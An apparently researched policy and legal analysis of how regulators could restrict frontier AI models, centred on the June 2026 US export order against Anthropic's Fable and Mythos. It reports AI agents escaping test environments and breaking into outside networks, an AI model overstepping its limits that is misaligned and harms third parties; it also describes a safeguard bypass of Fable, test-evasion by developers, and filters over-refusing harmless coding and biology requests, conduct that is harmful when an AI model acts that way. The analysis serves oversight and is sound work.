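An approved account can serve unapproved people even without a reseller. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, partly through a contractor's access, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog. A hardware key protects an account against a thief who has only the password, but not against an employee who lends the key to a friend or uses the account on someone else's behalf. Developers can look for sudden changes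 in an account's location or pattern of work, but a large team of legitimate users may produce the same changes.

#### The developer's own staff

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a company's internal use of its own model can be riskier than public use. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike the versions available to outside customers, an internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training another model.

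Tools for limiting internal use exist. OpenAI says it isolates Astra and similar models more strictly, monitors everything they do inside the company, and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. A regulator could in principle order a developer to limit internal use to certain teams or bar the model from AI research.

It is hard to check whether a developer obeys a restriction on internal use. Customers, journalists and competitors notice when a public product changes, but Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals. They also note that internal systems can change continuously, because no customer needs a stable version. A regulator who inspects a system in March might learn little about the one in use by April. California's and New York's laws require quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no independent way to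 verify them under either law.

A limit on sales could encourage internal use. If a regulator capped customers' requests, the developer could use the spare computing power for research on its next model. It would still lose revenue, but faster progress might make up for some of the loss. An order meant to slow a reckless developer would therefore have to cover its internal work too.

### How an outside body could check

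Inspectors can test a filter by opening ordinary accounts, sending requests that the order forbids and recording the answers. If the filter blocks all of 300 test requests, and those requests are a fair sample of the forbidden category, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests would get through. They would need about 3,000 requests, all blocked, to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. They should also send harmless requests, because otherwise a developer could pass by blocking everything.

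The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested Fable's safeguards, before and after the change in June. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Such tests give good evidence about the methods the testers try, but much weaker evidence about methods nobody has thought of. The testers should also use accounts that the developer cannot recognise, so that the developer cannot apply the restriction only to those accounts.

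An inspector would need records to check limits on users and volume. The inspector could pick active accounts at random and ask for the evidence the developer used to approve each one. To check a volume cap, the inspector could compare the usage logs with customers' invoices, since a developer that hid requests from the logs would also have to hide the payments. The order should require the developer to keep these records until the inspection is over, as the normal retention period may be only a month.

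Logs are limited as evidence because the developer writes them. A stronger check would be to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that produces cryptographic proof of the software running inside it. An outsider could then confirm that an answer came from a particular model with a particular filter on. Ansari estimates that developers could offer this within two or three years, but none of the four providers in the study yet does so through the service customers use to reach its models. The proof would also cover only that machine, and an unrestricted copy could be running on another.

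Somebody working inside the company has a better chance of finding such a copy. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

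Such evaluators could check whether the settings in use match the order, and ask staff whether anyone has an exemption. But unlike bank examiners, they work by agreement with the company they examine. To rely on them, a regulator would need the power to guarantee their access to account records, filter settings and internal systems, and to receive their findings before the developer redacts anything.

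## What happened when the United States restricted two Claude models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. A restriction on one group of users therefore had almost the same effect as revocation. Two weeks later the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and four days after that it lifted the remaining restrictions. The later measures, the list of approved organisations and a tighter filter on Fable, were scope restrictions that worked as intended. The order was a protective measure because its legal grounds concerned danger, not a breach of duty, although some officials talked about it as if Anthropic had deserved it.

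### From release to warning

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

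Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the hostility to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In the spring, the government approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of them was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order because an organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos.

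Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic what they had found, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other firms also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

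The two sides describe June 12 differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

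### The order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He described how to apply for a licence, warned of civil and criminal penalties, and kept the requirement in force "until further notice".

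The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Asking users for their passports would not have solved the problem quickly, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a customer's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff.

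Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

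The letter relied on two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for such a risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners, regardless of country.

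It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software did not, as long as no underlying technology or source code was transferred. Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country does not cover compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

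Rozenshtein thought the order was at least legally plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about how to carry out a cyberattack. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because its members thought existing law did not cover it. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it had asked for.

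### How serious was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Whether this was dangerous depends on how much it added to what attackers could already do.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's case in a social media post. He said that the technique got past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted abilities, and that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He also said that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. *White House’s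 export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a further motive, the suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass.

Anthropic called the technique a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of line with the report.

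Anthropic's account is better supported than the government's, because Anthropic named the models it tested and the government has published no technical evidence. But the company had a lot of money at stake, and its tests covered only what the researchers had extracted so far, even though someone who finds a small gap in a filter may later find a way to extract more.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that assessing models was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic reported that the center had praised Fable's original safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account unless the government was mainly worried about something other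 than the bypass, such as who already had access to Mythos.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington within two days of the order, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. This restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original restriction.

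A third letter, on June 30, removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable to the public on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't cover other techniques. Anthropic said the answers in the remaining cases might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also made commitments beyond repairing the flaw. It would give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and its technical staff would work alongside them. It would quickly notify officials about significant bypasses, let them test the safeguards it built in response, and share its reports on attackers with them before publishing. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to help develop a voluntary industry standard.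 Anthropic announced no penalty for breaking these promises.

The company is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

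If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could help a regulator choose between a quick repair and a suspension. But the developer should not do the scoring alone, because a low score lets it avoid a restriction.

#### The cost in false alarms

Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much more often the new classifier would block harmless coding requests. Within days, some users complained that Fable restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. On August 7 the company reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. This suggests that the earlier biology filter was much stricter than necessary. The reduction cannot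 show how many programmers the June change affected, because the biology and cybersecurity filters are separate.

The missing figure matters because false alarms can push defenders towards models outside a regulator's control. In July OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. Five senators wrote in a letter that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American frontier models refused too many of the necessary requests (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). If weaker models really could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, the stricter filter on Fable may have inconvenienced programmers without hindering attackers much.

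### Why a limit on some users became a withdrawal

The June 12 order formally restricted only one group of users, but it failed as a scope restriction because Anthropic could not identify that group on a Friday evening. The June 26 letter avoided this problem by exempting named organisations. Anthropic already knew which organisations used Mythos, and because the exemption covered their foreign employees, nobody had to check nationality.

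This solution suited Mythos because only vetted partners had ever had access to it. But Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a list of approved organisations could not have restored access for most of them quickly. Limiting Fable's capability was more practical because it let the public use the model again while blocking the behaviour that had alarmed the government.

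The Commerce Department might have started with such a limit. Fable already sent flagged cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the government could have asked Anthropic to send every request that looked related to cybersecurity there until the new classifier was ready. A crude filter would probably have been faster to build than an accurate one. Security professionals would have lost much of Fable's value for a few weeks, but a teacher or an accountant would hardly have noticed. But people who could trick the old filter might have tricked the broader one too, and an official who feared a serious attack that weekend could reasonably have refused to take that risk.

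The restrictions were also only ever eased, from a near-total stop to a partial return and then to a general release with a tighter filter. This resembles the inverted enforcement pyramid, but it provides no evidence on whether a mild restriction followed by the threat of a harsher one would have made Anthropic act sooner.

### Protection or punishment?

Both legal provisions behind the order concern national security risks, and neither required the government to prove that Anthropic had done anything wrong. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

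Other officials made the order sound more like a penalty. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause access. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the controls a punishment and expects the government to retaliate against companies that decline its supposedly voluntary tests.

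Whether the government singled Anthropic out unfairly depends on which danger it was trying to prevent. An administration official said that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. Restricting only the models with Mythos's abilities made sense if the government feared that the bypass might eventually expose all of those abilities. But if it was worried about what the Amazon researchers had actually extracted, the order should also have covered the other models that could produce the same material.

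The episode could still deter other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the process in the June 2 executive order. That process is voluntary, so he was in effect threatening to use a protective measure to enforce something the law does not require. Developers will probably take the threat seriously, but they cannot easily tell what would trigger it. In Anthropic's case alone, the trigger could have been a bypass, a slow response to officials, or access for a foreign company that officials distrusted.

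### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the day Mythos partly returned, and launched it broadly within weeks. OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do before the limited release. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

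This restriction was much less disruptive. No customer lost a service it already relied on, and OpenAI could identify the partners allowed to use the model. The main drawbacks were a short delay for the public and a head start for the chosen partners. Axios reported that OpenAI still told the government such reviews were not sustainable.

The comparison is weak evidence about safety, because the public does not know what the government looked for in GPT-5.6 or what it learned between June 26 and July 8. Anthropic's experience also influenced OpenAI's cooperation, since OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight. A staged launch only helps with dangers that somebody suspects in advance. The Amazon researchers found their technique after Fable was already public, when the choice was between restricting existing users and leaving them alone.

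### Secrecy and speed

Critics in both parties objected to how the government made its decision. On June 18 four members of the House asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to show to get the restriction lifted. In the letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the review and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before an emerging technology is identified. Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter did not require interagency review.

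The five senators complained in August that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the outcome privately. They wanted companies to have notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked how the government would distinguish between an isolated bypass, a fixable vulnerability, and a capability too dangerous to allow. They argued that without such rules, customers at home and abroad would plan for sudden loss of access and might choose Chinese models instead. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software security company Black Duck said that security leaders had already become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the global market.

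The government had a strong case for acting fast if it believed that a bypass might unlock Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A public consultation would have given attackers weeks to look for the weakness. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the view that Anthropic invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

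Urgency can justify the short notice on June 12, but it does not explain why, two weeks later, the government still had not published a test for lifting the order. Withholding the details from Anthropic protected no one, because Amazon had already told the company about the technique. California's DMV also acted immediately when it banned Waymo from freeways in November, but it named the danger and said what the company's cars would have to do before they could return. The Commerce Department could have sent Anthropic a similar explanation with the original letter and kept the technical details confidential.

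## Which laws would allow such restrictions on AI developers?

The European Union's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose AI model, but the Commission had not used this power by early December 2026. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers provide only for financial penalties. US federal agencies can sometimes limit a model's customers or uses under laws on exports, defence purchasing or consumer protection, though Congress wrote none of these laws for this purpose.

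### Article 93 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 93* page gives the text of the power. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider (roughly, the developer that puts a model on the market) to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
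- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

"Request" is a mild word for this, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Article 93 does not list which restrictions the Commission may impose. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. An order that confined a model to vetted customers or froze new accounts would limit that supply, so it probably counts as restricting the model's availability. An order to filter a dangerous capability fits better under the Commission's power to require measures that reduce a risk, which it can use only after an evaluation. A ban on one use, such as running power stations, could arguably come under either power.

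A regulator might most want to penalize a failure to report serious incidents, but the Article's compliance power does not mention Article 55, which contains that reporting duty. If a developer concealed an incident, the Commission could fine it, but could restrict its model only under the third power, whose sole stated condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Recital 164, an explanatory passage reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), lists restriction among the ways to enforce providers' obligations, which supports using it for such a breach. The developer could argue that a restriction isn't necessary if a fine would be enough.

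Article 93 also sets no minimum or maximum term for a restriction and no conditions for lifting it. The Commission would have to write these into each decision or leave the developer uncertain about them, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic.

#### Dialogue, hearing and fine

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter. For example, a developer might offer to limit a hacking capability to verified defenders. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this process to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Unlike Anthropic's promises to the US government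 in June, such a commitment would be legally binding, and the Commission could reopen a case if the developer broke it.

Providers also have the procedural rights in *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), part of an EU product safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

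Fines follow a separate procedure. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, gave inadequate or misleading information, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out an Article 93 measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for some of these failures, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

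The maximum fine for a developer with €30 billion in turnover would be €900 million. If a breach were worth €200 million to that developer, the Commission would have to impose the maximum fine for more than about 22% of such breaches to make them unprofitable on average. A restriction may therefore add less to deterrence in Europe than in places where fines are small. It would still stop a dangerous use sooner than a fine would, because the Commission must send a provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before fining it.

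That time limit comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that took effect on August 10. When the European Commission evaluates a model, the rules also let it demand the weights and any access that the developer's own employees have, and make the developer stop logging what the inspectors do. This would make it harder for a developer to recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted.

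The same rules let the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence that the provider broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Without such evidence, it could not order interim measures, but it could still use Article 93. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a new power.

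### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned developers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the models.

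Two incidents from the summer have become the first real test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

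The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no breach to penalise. It could still evaluate models the companies sell in the EU and ask for changes if it found a serious risk.

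The AI Office also has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more. Enforcement against American companies can also provoke a political backlash. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

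Ayres and Braithwaite would expect such a regulator to hesitate to order a recall. A restriction would be easier to defend, but Regnier grouped it with withdrawal and recall as a measure for extreme cases. If the Commission keeps to that view, it will treat restriction as a last resort, even though the law makes it available as a middle step.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about their compliance. Breaking these duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the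 state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for the companies concerned. A breach worth $200 million would still be profitable after 60 fines of $3 million.

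Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles registration more than licensing. The penalty for not filing, after notice and a hearing, is $1,000 a day. Over a full year that adds up to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

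New York came close to limiting deployment directly. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon. The 2026 amendments, published by the New York State Senate, repealed that version and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

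Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law includes a penalty that restricts a model's deployment, but prosecutors might be able to seek one under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows courts to issue injunctions against unlawful business practices, and New York's Attorney General can seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A court could conceivably order a developer that kept hiding incidents to stop adding customers until it fixed its reporting. But the developer would argue that the legislature had chosen a fine as the remedy, and a judge might prefer just to order the developer to report incidents. The federal government may also challenge the state laws, since a December 2025 executive order directed officials to contest state AI rules that the administration considered excessive.

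### Federal powers designed for other purposes

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gives the government no new power to restrict a model. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has granted them, but cannot create a new penalty for private companies by executive order. A developer that refuses the order's voluntary review therefore breaks no rule. If the government wanted to restrict that developer's model in response, it would have to rely on another law, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic.

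#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power to bar a company from one use of AI. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the chain had used the technology in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, without reasonable precautions against mistakes. Thousands of false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. Under the settlement, Rite Aid could still sell medicines and use cameras without facial recognition.

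The Rite Aid ban is a clear example of a scope restriction that followed misconduct. It had a fixed term of five years, so Rite Aid could not end it early by quickly fixing the system. After that, the company could use such a system again only with safeguards and testing, and would have to stop if it could not control the risks. But Rite Aid agreed to the ban, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed it on an unwilling company. Rite Aid also only used the technology and could run its shops without it, whereas a frontier developer's main business is its model.

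The FTC's power over frontier developers is narrower than the Rite Aid case might suggest. A developer's claim to have a safeguard that it had switched off could be deceptive advertising. Hiding an incident from a regulator would be harder to bring under the FTC's authority, unless the developer also misled its customers. FTC orders are meant to prevent further violations and must be reasonably related to the unlawful conduct, so the agency could not openly restrict a model just to punish its developer.

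An agency can also withdraw these orders when its priorities change. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, from selling any service dedicated to generating customer reviews. It set that order aside in December 2025 after deciding that its complaint was legally inadequate and that the order burdened AI innovation.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon can limit a developer's customers by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced this step against Anthropic on February 27, 2026, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. He claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic said the formal notice in March covered only the use of Claude in work on defence contracts, so contractors could still use it for other business.

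The Pentagon had issued its designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California blocked one designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other while it considered the case, so Anthropic was still shut out of defence contracts at that point.

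The Pentagon could have ended its own contracts if it disliked Anthropic's terms, as any buyer may. The designation also restricted what other companies could buy. Congress wrote these powers to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems, but Anthropic had been open about the limits it wanted. The case is a warning against using a security power as an informal penalty, because a court may examine whether the stated reason is the real one.

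### Proposals in Washington

Most federal proposals would allow the government to block a model or fine its developer, with little in between.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is an intermediate restriction on internal use, but it would be a condition of development for every developer that reached the threshold, not a penalty for misconduct. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", a rule that serves the companies it regulates.

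A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that maximum, fines for a single violation would take 800 days to reach $200 million. Daily fines suit a continuing breach, such as a missing safety report, better than a one-time concealment of an incident.

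Other bills would block deployment or development. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligent systems and some of their precursors, and would pause advanced development. Soares also mentions a proposal for a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a model that posed a severe risk.

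A power to block could in theory support milder orders, because an agency that may refuse permission can often grant it with conditions. The FDA's power to require "elements to assure safe use" (ETASU) for some drugs works this way. But Congress set out those conditions in the drug law, and an American court might not infer a similar power from a law that only lets an agency block.

### The legal limits on a restriction order

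#### Authority

An American agency needs authority from Congress to issue any such order. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies impose only sanctions authorised by law, and it defines a sanction to include a "limitation" on a person's freedom. The Supreme Court has made it harder to find this authority in old or general laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for regulatory decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. An agency that used a law written for another purpose to restrict a model with hundreds of millions of users would risk losing in court on both grounds.

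The order must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because it was unclear exactly what LabMD had to do. An order that restricted a model until its developer made it "safe" could be challenged for the same reason.

#### Notice and a hearing

The US Constitution generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something it has a right to. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, but a penalty for a past breach can usually wait a few weeks for a hearing.

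Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual provisions for court review. That helps explain how the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models within hours and without a hearing. This speed is useful in a crisis but makes export law a poor basis for punishment.

If a federal agency limited deployment under a statute that described the limit as punishment, the developer might demand a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission are entitled to a jury trial if the agency seeks civil fines. The ruling may not apply to limits on deployment, because it concerned money and judges have traditionally issued injunctions without juries.

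#### Proportionality

EU measures must be suitable for their aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden. These requirements favour a restriction over a recall whenever the restriction would work. They could also favour a fine over a restriction if customers would bear most of the restriction's burden.

American law has no equally general test. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, but a limit on sales probably doesn't count as a fine because it involves no payment to the government. A developer challenging such a limit would have to rely on the statute that authorized it or argue that the agency had acted arbitrarily.

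#### Free speech

The First Amendment is a developer's most ambitious defence in the United States. A language model produces text, its developer chooses what kind of text, and millions of people use it to find information and express themselves. The developer could therefore argue that stopping a release is a prior restraint, an order that prevents speech before it happens, which American courts almost never allow. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close a newspaper because of what it had already published. A regulator that restricted a model because of its past answers would be doing something similar. The argument is especially strong for open-weight models, since releasing one means publishing files, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

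The government's best reply is that it would be punishing conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop for a year because prostitution took place there. The closure interrupted the sale of books, but the offence had nothing to do with them. By the same reasoning, a regulator could restrict a model because its developer hid an incident, regardless of what the model writes. But the Court distinguished laws that single out businesses engaged in expression, and a law on frontier developers might count as such a law if judges treat models as expressive.

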